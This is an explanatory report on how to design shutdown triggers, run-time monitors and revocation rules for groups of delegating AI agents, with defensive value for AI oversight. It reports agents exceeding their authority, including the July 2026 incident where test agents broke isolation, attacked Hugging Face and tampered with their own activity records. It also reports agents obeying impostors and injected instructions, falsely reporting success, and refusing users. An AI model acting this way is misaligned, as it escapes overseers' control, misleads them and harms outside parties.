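Agents also drop errors at some rate δ per round. According to the model, a small error initially grows if

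βρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), the spectral radius of the message network, measures how strongly messages feed back through the group. For an orchestrator that exchanges messages with four sub-agents, ρ(A) is 2. With the fitted value of β = 0.67 for centralised groups, the left side is 1.34. Since δ can't exceed 1, the error would grow even if every agent that held it dropped it each round. The principal would have to make agents less likely to accept it in the first place.

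However, this condition isn't a safe test of a design. If messages travel only one way down a chain, ρ(A) is 0, so the condition never holds, but an error at the top can still reach every agent one step at a time.

An error can also spread widely without coming from a trusted source if it sounds official or urgent. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in fewer than one run in eight for most combinations of framework and task. When they made such a claim look official or urgent, it reached the final result in more than three-quarters of runs for every task in five of the six frameworks, and in about a third to a half of runs in the sixth.

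Their proposed defence splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims already confirmed. It blocks contradictory claims and either verifies uncertain ones or marks them as unverified. In their own tests, this kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Correcting the error earlier also reduced the contaminated work, from an average of 3.9 rounds when corrected at the sixth step to one round when corrected at the second.

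A simpler check is possible for the purchasing agent. If the harness compares every order with the manager's original requirements, a sub-agent's false report can't change the number of servers the group may buy, no matter how many agents repeat it.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Some of the weak rows reflect a general limit on monitors, which the computer scientist Fred Schneider described in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it before it violates a policy, based only on what the program has done so far.

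Such a monitor can enforce a policy only under two conditions. First, each run must comply or not by itself, without comparison to other possible runs. Second, every violation must occur at a definite step, after which nothing can repair it. If P(σ) means that run σ complies, the second condition is

not P(σ) ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: not P(σ[..i]τ)

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run and τ is any continuation. Computer scientists call a policy that meets both conditions a safety property.

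The ban on unapproved suppliers meets both, because the first payment to such a supplier is a violation whatever happens later. An instruction to buy capacity at some point, with no deadline, does not meet both, because however long the agent has done nothing, it could still buy some in the next step. If the deadline is the 20th hour, the agent fails at a definite moment, but a monitor can only detect the failure. It can't prevent it by halting the agent, because that doesn't buy any capacity.

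The limit on total spending also meets the conditions if one monitor observes all five agents' payments as a single run.

Whether the wrong-purpose purchase is a violation depends on how the manager defines one. If the violation is using the servers for another project, the payment isn't yet a violation, because the agent could still use them properly. The violation occurs when the other project's work starts on them. A monitor could prevent this if it controlled the servers, but not if it controlled only payments.

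Policies about influence fail the first condition. Suppose the agent must not let one supplier's confidential quote affect its negotiations with another. A single run can't show whether the agent complied, because that depends on what it would have written without seeing the quote. For this reason, Schneider concludes that such monitors can't enforce restrictions on information flow. The manager could instead assign each supplier to a separate sub-agent and block communication between the sub-agents.

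Even when both conditions are met, a monitor can enforce the policy only if it observes the relevant step, recognises it, and can halt the agent before the step takes effect.

### Whether monitoring can be complete

McCann (2026) argues more broadly in *The Two Boundaries* that monitoring can't be complete. The first boundary encloses everything a system can do, and the second encloses everything its policies cover. Nothing checks the actions that a system can take but no policy covers. Policies for things the system can't do, which McCann calls "theater", offer no protection but may create a false sense of security. A principal can avoid both problems by listing the agent's tools and their possible effects before assigning triggers to them.

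The mathematical part of the argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Compliance with a policy is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it complies.

However, Rice's theorem only rules out a checker that is always right, both when it accepts a program and when it rejects one. A cautious checker can reject every program that violates the policy if it may also reject some that comply. McCann acknowledges that an imperfect checker may miss violations, raise false alarms or both, and that restricting the programming language can make the question decidable. A set of triggers can therefore catch every violation if the principal accepts enough false stops.

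Checking an action at the commit point is also easier than predicting what a program will do, because the check covers one specific payment and can look up whether the supplier is on the list. Even a limited agent is hard to predict. With three tools and 100 possible settings for each, there are 300¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²⁴, possible sequences of ten actions.

McCann's alternative relies on checks of this kind. Programs can only produce structured requests, and a single checkpoint decides whether to carry them out. This takes the idea behind Faramesh further, because the programs have no other way to produce an effect. McCann, whose company Mashin has built such a system, measured almost no extra delay, but most existing agent frameworks would need a redesign to use it.

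A checkpoint that nothing can bypass still needs the right policy. In one of McCann's examples, a filter scans an agent's outgoing emails, but the agent can also send sensitive data through its web browser. Under the proposed design, the browser request would have to pass the checkpoint too. But if the checkpoint only checks whether the agent may use the browser, it will approve the request. McCann accepts that the design would enforce even a bad policy.

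McCann also offers a calculation. If a monitor covers 99% of an agent's actions and each action is independently covered or not, the chance that it covers all 100 actions in a run is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The other 63% of runs contain at least one unchecked action. To check every action in 99% of runs, the monitor would need to check 99.99% of actions.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that whether one action is covered is independent of whether the others are, which is doubtful. Coverage usually depends on the tool, so an agent that uses the same three tools all day may have every action covered or may hit the same gap repeatedly. If each run were either entirely covered or entirely uncovered, only 1% of runs would contain a gap. But an agent that is refused on the usual routes may try others, which makes it more likely to find the gap than the calculation assumes.

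Most unchecked actions will also be within the agent's authority. If one action in 1,000 exceeds that authority, and unchecked actions are no more likely to do so than checked ones, only about 0.1% of 100-action runs will contain an unchecked action that exceeds it. That is far below 63%, but it is still ten runs in 10,000.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Several alarms sounded before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, but none led to a lasting stop. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities in an environment isolated from the internet. The agents were authorized to attack their assigned targets, but not to contact each other or attack another company.

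METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how far the agents exceeded this authority. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although they were meant to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to over a thousand transcripts but analysed most of them with AI tools that it considers often unreliable.

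The messages and files average about 58 per agent. AgentCity's default limit of 120 messages on one task would not have stopped an agent with that many. The agents would have passed a limit on their combined total on the first evening, but a meter can only count messages on channels that somebody knows about.

Structural triggers were better suited to this case. If agents must remain isolated, any message between them is a breach, even if its content is harmless. But a register of which agent started which would not have been enough. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that led back to it. It had not started them, so the register would not have listed them as its sub-agents.

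Behavioural alarms did fire, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The table lists the main warnings.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of how significant the messages were. |
| 27 June | An alert reported scanning of the internal network. | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping it was not required. |
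| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service under heavy use by agents. | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual use of internal accounts. | OpenAI stopped the test and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day. |

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, two weeks after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The June alert worked as a trigger, but there was no shutdown condition because no rule required the staff to stop the test. Under the strict definition, a complete set of triggers would have fired before June, because agents had already exceeded their authority in May.

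Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came three days later and concerned activity on its own systems. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which linked the two investigations. A principal should therefore give outsiders a way to reach somebody who can stop its agents. The attack began on a Saturday, and *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that serious alarms now reach a responder within minutes on any day.

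OpenAI claims that its current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this claim in hindsight about its own system, and METR's investigation didn't examine the claim. An earlier alert might also have changed little without an obligation to stop. METR found that some agents had tampered with records of their own activity, which is another reason for triggers to use records that agents can't alter.

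A limit on fruitless effort might have prevented some of the excesses. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to take part. Stopping agents that had made no progress for a long time would have removed many of the participants, but it would also have made the test worse at its purpose of measuring what the models could do with more effort.

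### Failures in a shared laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied smaller failures in more ordinary surroundings. They gave six agents email accounts, access to group chats, and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual computers. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The table shows seven of the results.

| What happened | Authority exceeded | Trigger that could have fired | What revealed it |
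|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wiped its email setup to protect a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. | Forbidden action | Structural: deletion requires the owner's approval | The agent's announcement and the loss of its email access |
| An agent refused to give out a social security number, then sent an entire email that contained it. | Forbidden recipient | Structural: a check of the recipient | The researcher who received it |
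| Two agents answered each other for about an hour, and one set up a job with no end. | Too long | Economic: a limit on messages or running time | The researcher who had set up the exchange |
| Ten emails with large attachments disabled a mail server. | Too much in total | Economic: a limit on storage | The owner, who was watching the server |
| An agent deleted its own files on the orders of an impostor using its owner's name. | Forbidden action | Structural: a check of the permanent account number | The researcher playing the impostor |
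| An agent followed rules in a document that an outsider could edit, and removed people from a chat server. | Forbidden action | Structural: a list of people who may order removals | The researcher who had edited the document |
| An agent sent a false warning to all its contacts at an impostor's request. | Passed-on error | Structural: a check of the sender's identity | Recipients who asked about it |

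These cases show that such failures can occur, but not how often. The researchers provoked most of the failures, so they knew where to look for them. The agents resisted other attempts, including requests to forge an email's sender and to alter stored emails. Shapira and colleagues had given the agents far broader permissions than the framework's developers recommend for agents that deal with several people.

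The editable document shows how a structural trigger can miss a change. The agent's memory contained only a link to the document, so a fingerprint of the memory file would have stayed the same when the outsider added new rules. The fingerprint would have to cover every document from which the agent takes instructions, or the harness would have to prevent the agent from taking instructions from documents that others can edit.

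One case combined slow change with a failure to act. A researcher complained that an agent had published his name, and he rejected each remedy it offered as insufficient. The agent first offered to remove the name, then deleted its notes about several people and agreed to leave the chat server. After that, it refused to answer other users until its owner told it to stay. Each concession was close to the previous one, so comparing each step with the last would have been unlikely to raise an alarm.

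An agent can also fail to act because of a component outside the principal's control. One agent's model provider repeatedly cut off its answers on politically sensitive topics, returning only an "unknown error". A trigger on repeated errors could have alerted the owner, but stopping the agent wouldn't have produced the missing answers.

Shapira and colleagues also describe a false stop. An owner shut down one of two agents, thinking they were stuck in an endless conversation, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. A log of who had started each exchange would have shown this.

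Several agents also reported success when they had failed. The agent that wiped its email setup claimed to have deleted the secret, but the message was still in the online mailbox. A trigger that relies on such reports would miss this failure, so the trigger should check the mailbox directly.

### Triggers based on harm and refusal by default

A harm-based trigger fires when damage appears, such as an outage, a customer complaint or an unexplained loss. It doesn't have to identify what the agent did wrong, so it can reveal failures that nobody foresaw. The investigation of the June alert had not established how much control the agents had gained, but the service failure in early July led OpenAI to discover it.

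Damage usually appears after the commit point, so a harm-based trigger can shorten an incident but rarely prevents its first excess. It also misses excesses that cause no visible damage, such as reading another project's invoices. Damage can also have causes other than an agent exceeding its authority. If a power cut takes down the project's website, stopping the purchasing agent could prevent it from buying replacement capacity.

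The principal may not be able to observe damage to outsiders. For example, a spending meter at OpenAI would not have registered Hugging Face's losses. Outsiders can report the damage, but their reports arrive late and some will be mistaken or malicious.

Under refusal by default, by contrast, the harness refuses any action that it can't confirm is authorised, or asks the principal about it. If the harness checked every action, the statement of authority was accurate and the records were correct, no action that exceeded the agent's authority would go through.

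The manager's workload depends on how many legitimate actions the harness can't confirm. Suppose a run contains 100 legitimate actions, and the harness has an independent 5% chance of failing to confirm each one. The chance of completing the run without a refusal is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The manager would answer five questions per run on average. At five minutes each, the questions from 1,000 runs would take about 417 hours.

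Applying the default only to irreversible actions takes much less time. If a run contains three purchases and one email to a supplier, the harness would send 0.2 questions per run on average, and the questions from 1,000 runs would take about 17 hours to answer. But unconfirmed reversible actions would go ahead, so many small changes could still add up.

Refusing by default doesn't work when the harness can never confirm what a purchase is for, because it would block every such purchase. The manager first needs a way to make the purpose checkable, such as delivery to the project's own account.

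OpenAI has adopted a similar default for alarms. If responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If this rule had applied to the June alert, the staff would have been expected to pause the test, because they had confirmed that the scanning was real.

Refusing by default also makes failures to act more likely. If the purchasing agent asks about its last order while the manager is asleep, the project's rental may lapse before anyone answers.

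## Specifying shutdown when agents delegate to other agents

Stopping an orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop its sub-agents. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises this gap in the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. The profile is the University of California, Berkeley's adaptation of a US government AI risk framework to agents. According to the critique, the profile recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards against agents circumventing shutdown, but it treats the agent as a single entity. The critique points out that by the time somebody stops an agent, it may have delegated tasks, distributed access keys and started several lines of work in parallel.

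The critique is of a 55-page document, but PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the February 2026 release is 67 pages long. Another version of the profile may therefore cover sub-agents more fully.

The critique instead proposes several layers of control, all from a catalogue by the same author: a kill switch that saves the agent's state, a way to isolate the agent and reverse its changes, controls on messages between agents, and limits on how fast and how widely agents can act. The limits would reduce the harm that leftover sub-agents can do, but a principal who applied every layer would still have to decide which agents should stop.

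### Five questions to settle

The table lists what the shutdown conditions must specify when agents delegate, with possible answers for the purchasing agent and its four sub-agents.

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Which triggers does a sub-agent inherit? | All of the orchestrator's limits on authority, which the orchestrator may tighten but not loosen. |
| Which triggers apply to the group's total? | The limits on spending, refusals and the number of sub-agents. |
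| Who may stop whom? | The finance manager and the harness may stop any agent. The orchestrator may stop only the agents it started. |
| What happens to a sub-agent whose parent is gone? | It stops within five minutes unless the manager gives it a new parent. |
| What binds an agent run by another organisation? | A contract requires its operator to stop it on request, and the manager's own systems refuse its requests in the meantime. |

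The manager should settle these points before the agents start. If the orchestrator wrote the shutdown conditions for its sub-agents, it could leave some out.

### Triggers that a sub-agent inherits

A sub-agent shouldn't be able to do anything its parent couldn't do. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, enforce this with a monitor that runs outside the language model. Each grant of authority specifies its holder, its purpose, the types of data the holder may use, the operations it may perform, the destinations to which it may send data, and how many further levels of delegation it allows. A parent can create a grant for a child only if

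purpose(child) is the same as, or part of, purpose(parent)

data(child) ⊆ data(parent)

operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)

destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)

levels(child) < levels(parent)

The monitor also refuses the delegation if the parent has no levels left or no longer holds a valid grant. If the finance manager gives the purchasing agent one level, the purchasing agent can delegate to sub-agents, but they can't delegate further.

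In the paper's example, an orchestrator has permission to summarise a confidential contract and send the summary to the user or an internal system. It asks a sub-agent to format the summary and grants it permission to change the text and return it to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the monitor rejects the grant before the sub-agent starts.

These grants have no expiry times, although Tran-Truong and colleagues note that deployments could add them. A child's grant should end no later than its parent's. Otherwise, if every grant lasts an hour, a sub-agent started in the 59th minute of its parent's grant could run for nearly an hour after the parent's authority ended, and could start another sub-agent that ran for nearly an hour beyond that.

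Behavioural triggers are harder to inherit because normal behaviour depends on the agent's job. An orchestrator that makes 40 calls per task may be stuck, while a sub-agent that compares prices may need 200. Requiring the sub-agent's limit to be at least as strict as the orchestrator's would stop it during normal work. The manager should set these thresholds separately for each role, and the orchestrator should not be able to change them.

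Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows in which the agents read material containing malicious instructions. It blocked all 45 violations and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. They acknowledge that this only confirms that the monitor follows its own rules, because every violation was outside the grant by design. Two small language models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 attacked runs, so the agents couldn't be relied on to stay within their grants without the monitor.

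In a longer test, agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. With DelegateGuard, the share of attacked workflows that leaked data fell from 84% to 20%, and all 45 ordinary workflows finished. The nine remaining leaks all went through public comments on code, which the agents had permission to post. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor that ignores an action's content and volume can prevent such leaks, because it cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret.

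A mistake in the principal's original grant also passes down the chain. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The manager should therefore check the original grant especially carefully, because the delegation rules can't correct mistakes in it.

### Triggers on the group's total

Narrowing each sub-agent's authority doesn't limit what several sub-agents do together. Dividing a budget among them solves this for money, as described earlier. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets ceilings on six quantities: levels of delegation, computing cost, irreversible effects, sensitivity of data, combinations of actions across different domains, and a score for possible damage called the blast radius. The ceilings can only fall with each delegation, and each sub-agent starts with its parent's usage already counted against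 its ceilings.

For the blast radius, the organisation gives each resource a score from 0 to 1. An agent can use a resource only if

score(resource) ≤ ceiling − amount already used

Suppose the purchasing agent has a ceiling of 1 and has used 0.6 when it starts a sub-agent. The sub-agent has only the remaining 0.4, so it can't use a payment account with a score of 0.5. If the sub-agent's usage started at zero, the purchasing agent could get around its ceiling by delegating.

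Muruaga proves that the available resources can only stay the same or shrink at each step along a chain of agents. But this isn't enough when agents work in parallel. If four sub-agents each start from the same 0.6 and use another 0.4, the group's total is 2.2. As with spending, the agents need a shared count to keep the total at 1.

Agents can together exceed their authority even when each action is permitted by itself. For example, one sub-agent might read the project's usage records and pass them to another, which emails them to a supplier. Muruaga's system checks every request against what has already happened in the session and refuses any that would complete a prohibited combination.

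If the manager prohibits the combination of reading usage records and sending email, this could easily block legitimate work, because the purchasing agents need to read the records to plan purchases and also need to email suppliers for quotes. A narrower rule might prohibit only emails with attachments after an agent has read the records, but it wouldn't stop the agent from copying figures into the email itself.

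Muruaga simulated a compromised agent by inserting an attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate tool call. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that include planted instructions, the rate of successful data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas tested. The agents' performance on their legitimate tasks was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 in the other. These are again an author's tests of his own design, but they give some idea of how much useful work such checks might prevent.

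When a group-wide trigger fires, the harness has to respond across the whole group. If the shared spending total reaches its trigger and the harness stops only the agent that made the last purchase, the other four can keep spending. The harness should block purchases by all five agents, though it could still let the orchestrator write its report.

A shutdown triggered by one sub-agent's conduct can be narrower. If a sub-agent tries to edit the list of approved suppliers, the harness can stop it and any agents it has started while the others continue. But the orchestrator may have ordered the edit and could give a replacement the same instruction. The manager could specify that the orchestrator must also stop if a second sub-agent is stopped for the same reason.

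### Ending a grant and everything below it

In DelegateGuard, revoking a grant also revokes every grant made from it, directly or through other agents. Before each action, the monitor checks the agent's grant and all the grants above it, back to the user. Otherwise, a sub-agent waiting in a queue could resume work after somebody has cancelled the orchestrator's task.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five cases of this kind, in which a sub-agent tried to send data to its usual destination after the cancellation. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five attempts because the destinations were still on it. DelegateGuard refused all five. The sample is tiny, but the result doesn't depend on chance, because a list of destinations doesn't record whose authority the sub-agent is using.

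Refusing a sub-agent's actions doesn't end its process. The sub-agent could keep generating text and adding to the model bill, so the harness should also shut it down.

Each grant in DelegateGuard has at most one parent. If two orchestrators share a sub-agent, it can hold a separate grant from each, and revoking one leaves the other valid. A system that stops every agent below an orchestrator, instead of revoking grants, will also stop a shared sub-agent that still has authority from the other orchestrator.

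### Agents with more than one parent

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for shared agents based on a delegation graph, in which agents are points and grants are arrows. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of grants leads to it from the principal. If the principal withdraws grant e from graph G, the agents that must stop are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

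where reach(G) is the set of agents that paths from the principal can reach. In other words, the rule stops the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal but aren't afterwards.

Suppose the finance manager, R, grants authority to two orchestrators, A and B. Both delegate to S, a price-search agent. A also delegates to C, which arranges purchases and delegates to D, an ordering agent that another organisation runs. The table shows what happens when R withdraws the grant to A.

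| Agent | Paths before the withdrawal | Paths after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R → A | None | Stops |
| B | R → B | R → B | Continues |
| S | R → A → S and R → B → S | R → B → S | Continues |
| C | R → A → C | None | Stops |
| D | R → A → C → D | None | Stops |

All five agents are reachable before the withdrawal, and only B and S are reachable afterwards, so A, C and D must stop. A plain cascade would stop A and everything below it, including S. B would then lose its price-search agent, although nobody had withdrawn B's authority. A cascade limited to A's own organisation would miss D and still stop S unnecessarily.

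A harness can find the correct set by tracing the arrows from R twice, once with the withdrawn grant and once without it. Liu and colleagues did this in about two milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents.

The seemingly simpler rule of stopping an agent once it has no grants left works for the graph above, but would fail if D also granted authority to C. After A stopped, C would still have a grant from D, and D would still have one from C, so both would continue without any authority from R. VERA's model excludes such loops by treating repeated calls as separate events. This matters in practice because 29 of the 47 workflow graphs that Liu and colleagues extracted from public applications contained loops.

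When several grants are withdrawn at once, the harness has to calculate their combined effect. Removing only R → A stops A, C and D, and removing only R → B stops B. If R withdraws both grants, S must stop too, because no path to it remains. Calculating each withdrawal separately and combining the results would leave S running, since S survives either one alone. In nearly 40,000 simulated sets of withdrawals, separate calculations missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. This can happen when somebody shuts down a whole project, which is also when a leftover agent is easiest to overlook.

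### What the shared agent may still do

After R withdraws A's authority, S should keep only the permissions B granted it. If A allowed S to read the project's invoices and B allowed it to read only public price lists, S must lose access to the invoices. The harness therefore has to apply the rule to each permission separately. Liu and colleagues make this possible by recording the resource, action and constraints for every grant. S should also stop accepting tasks from A, and any task already in progress needs a separate rule.

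The rule identifies agents that have lost their authority, but not agents that have become unsafe. Suppose A misreports how many servers the project needs, and the manager stops A for this reason. S still has authority, but it may have adopted the false figure and could pass it to B. The manager may want to pause S until someone has checked its data.

Withdrawing one grant also won't stop a shared agent that is misbehaving. If S starts sending records to outsiders, it can continue under B's authority after A → S is removed. The manager has to revoke all of S's authority, then find out which other agents depended on S. Liu and colleagues consider this kind of revocation appropriate when someone has stolen an agent's key. Each shutdown condition should therefore specify whether it withdraws a grant or stops an agent.

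The rule also assumes that authority from one parent is enough. If S may work only with approval from both A and B, removing R → A should stop S, so the plain cascade would be correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that joint approvals need a different rule.

The tests of VERA covered 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. Thirteen of these included an agent with more than one parent. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another valid parent, VERA kept the agent running every time, while the plain cascade stopped it every time. Over all 1,960 withdrawals, the plain cascade stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. A cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49.0%, and it failed to stop all the agents it should have in each of the 880 cases where a withdrawal affected another organisation.

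VERA's perfect score is unsurprising because Liu and colleagues judged every method against VERA's own rule. They also designed the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often the simpler methods would fail in ordinary use. However, 31 of the 47 graphs from public applications had a point with more than one parent, which is some evidence that sharing is common.

### Who may stop whom

In VERA, only the organisation that issued a grant can withdraw it, and that organisation must sign the withdrawal. The manager's company could withdraw C → D because it runs C. It couldn't withdraw a grant from D to another agent, but withdrawing C → D would also end that agent's authority unless the agent had another path from R. In the tests, VERA rejected all 500 unauthorised withdrawals.

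Someone could also try to cause a false stop by hiding a grant. If A's organisation presented the graph without B → S, removing its own grant would make S appear to have no authority left. VERA prevents this by having the organisation that runs S sign a list of all the grants S has accepted. VERA rejected all 260 attempts to omit a grant from the evidence.

Within one organisation, letting any sub-agent stop any other would allow a single faulty one to halt all the work, but if only the orchestrator could stop them, nobody could do so when the orchestrator was at fault. One solution is to let every agent raise an alarm but let only the harness and the manager stop agents elsewhere in the group.

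The orchestrator also needs to be able to stop its own sub-agents, for example when it no longer needs them. If two orchestrators, A and B, share a sub-agent S, A may withdraw its own grant to S but should not be able to end S's process while B is still using it.

### Sub-agents whose parent is gone

An orchestrator can disappear without anybody having revoked its authority. It may crash, or it may finish its task and end before its sub-agents do. The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026, recommends three controls for sub-agents that are left running:

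- **Recursive shutdown:** an orchestrator that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to shut down too.
- **Limited lifespans:** every agent shuts down after a set time, even if no signal reaches it.
- **Population and resource caps:** the platform limits how many sub-agents can run at once, how often they can make calls, and how many resources they can use.

The framework is an analysis, not a test of these controls, and doesn't commit the Australian government to adopting them.

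Recursive shutdown is the only one of these controls that can stop the sub-agents together with their parent. But if the orchestrator has to send the shutdown signal, it can't do so after it crashes. The harness should therefore send the signal, using its own register of which agent started which. Lifespans and caps limit the damage if the register is incomplete or the signal gets lost.

Sub-agents need short lifespans to limit spending. At the earlier maximum rate of $200 a minute, a sub-agent with 50 minutes left could commit the whole $10,000 after its parent stopped. The harness can set a lifespan of a few minutes and renew it, like the short-lived credentials described earlier, as long as the parent is running and has authority. A parent waiting for the manager's approval should count as running, because otherwise its sub-agents would stop unnecessarily.

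A cap on how many sub-agents can run at once can also reveal sub-agents left over from a crash. If the cap is four and all four sub-agents survive the orchestrator's crash, the restarted orchestrator can't start any more until the old ones end. This delays legitimate work, but it shows that something is wrong. Without a cap, the new orchestrator could start four more sub-agents and leave eight running.

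Sometimes a sub-agent should keep running after its parent stops. In the example graph, the manager might want to replace A but let C finish arranging a purchase. The manager could first grant authority directly to C and then withdraw R → A. Only A would stop, because C and D would still have paths from R. If the manager withdrew R → A first, C and D would have to stop until the new grant took effect.

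### Agents run by another organisation

VERA's rule identifies D as an agent that must stop, but the manager's company doesn't control the computer on which D runs. Liu and colleagues don't cover how the news of a withdrawal reaches other organisations. They suggest allowing for actions that an agent takes before the withdrawal becomes effective:

actions at risk = rate × (credential lifetime + delivery delay)

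If D can place two orders a minute, its credential lasts five minutes and the news takes one minute to arrive, D could place 12 orders without authority. The manager could reduce that number by shortening the credential's lifetime or by limiting how quickly D can order.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how far an organisation's control extends. When one organisation runs every agent, it can stop all of them. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each can stop only its own agents, while the platform can restrict or pause what passes between them. On the open internet, no party can force everyone's agents to shut down.

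Even with agreed rules, organisations can't always undo an action that has crossed from one to another. In one of the framework's examples, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company then has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues recommend confirming the agent's authority just before the deal and allowing a cooling-off period in which the principal can still intervene.

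Outside such an agreement, those who might accept a credential may not learn that it has been withdrawn, because there is no reliable way to tell them all without a central provider. Short-lived credentials help, but Reid and colleagues note that they suit long-running agents poorly. There is also no established way to halt agents on several platforms at once, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it did so.

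The manager's company can still refuse D's requests, cancel the credentials it has issued and stop paying for D's orders. A contract can require the other organisation to stop D, and any agents D has started, within a set time and to confirm that it has done so. The contract should also name the party responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted its authority.

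A contract may provide compensation if D continues, but it can't prevent an order; that requires a check D can't avoid. If D can only prepare orders and the manager's company has to release them, the company can block every order after the withdrawal, even if D hasn't stopped. But if D can place orders through its own account, the manager's triggers may not detect them until the supplier sends an invoice.

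## Deciding what happens when a trigger fires

When a trigger fires, the harness could refuse a single order or shut down the purchasing agent and all four sub-agents. The finance manager should choose the response in advance, because the harness may have only seconds to act. The table lists six possible responses, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Example | When it is suitable | What can go wrong |
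|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | The harness blocks a $2,400 purchase. | The check can identify the forbidden action before it takes effect. | The agent tries another route. |
| Slow the agent | The agent may place one order every ten minutes. | Harm builds up through many small actions. | A single order does all the damage. |
| Narrow its authority | The agent may compare prices but not buy. | The problem concerns one permission. | The agent misuses a permission it still has. |
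| Pause it for a human decision | The harness holds a non-refundable order. | The alarm is unreliable and the action is irreversible. | Nobody answers. |
| Stop the agent | The harness ends a sub-agent that tried to edit the supplier list. | The problem affects everything the agent does next. | The orchestrator starts a replacement with the same instructions. |
| Stop the whole group | The harness halts all five agents after a false report has spread among them. | The agents share the problem, or nobody knows its source. | Useful work stops too, and the project's rental may lapse. |

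### Matching the response to the alarm

A response is worth its cost if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, H is the harm the response would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of responding if it isn't.

In the earlier example of a behavioural trigger, only one alarm in 106 was real. Suppose a real alarm means the agent is about to waste $1,900 on a non-refundable order. Responding to an alarm then prevents an average loss of about $18. Holding the order while the manager checks it might cost $5, which is worth paying if the manager can recognise a bad order. Stopping the agent might cost $200 in lost work, far more than the $18 it would save on average. But suppose a second check raises the probability that the alarm is real to one half. Responding then prevents an average loss of $950, while needless stops cost an average of $100 per alarm, so stopping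 the agent becomes reasonable.

H depends partly on whether the action can be undone. If the supplier allows free cancellation for a day, the manager can cancel a bad order in that time, so recording the alarm may be enough.

The right response also depends on how fast the agents can spend. At their maximum combined rate of $1,000 a minute, the five agents could spend the entire $10,000 in ten minutes. If the manager takes 30 minutes to answer an alarm and the agents continue at that rate, the money could be gone before the manager decides. Slowing each agent to $20 a minute would limit spending to $3,000 in that time. This works only if the agents buy in small amounts, because one $2,000 purchase would use up most of the $3,000.

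When stopping would cause harm, the harness can leave the essential part of the work running. For example, it could block new purchases but still let the agent renew the project's current rental at the usual price.

OpenAI advises developers to deny unauthorised actions and to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval. If no reviewer is available, the change should not go ahead. A request from the purchasing agent would therefore be refused if nobody answered it within a set time, and the manager would need a separate arrangement for anything that can't wait, such as the rental.

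### Whether the operator can stop one agent

The manager can choose a narrow response only if the system supports it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had no documented way, even though they run autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let users stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity Comet, could not easily intervene during a task.

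Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a product may have a stop function that isn't documented, or a documented one that doesn't work. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries, and the products may have changed since. Someone choosing a platform should therefore try the stop function during a real task.

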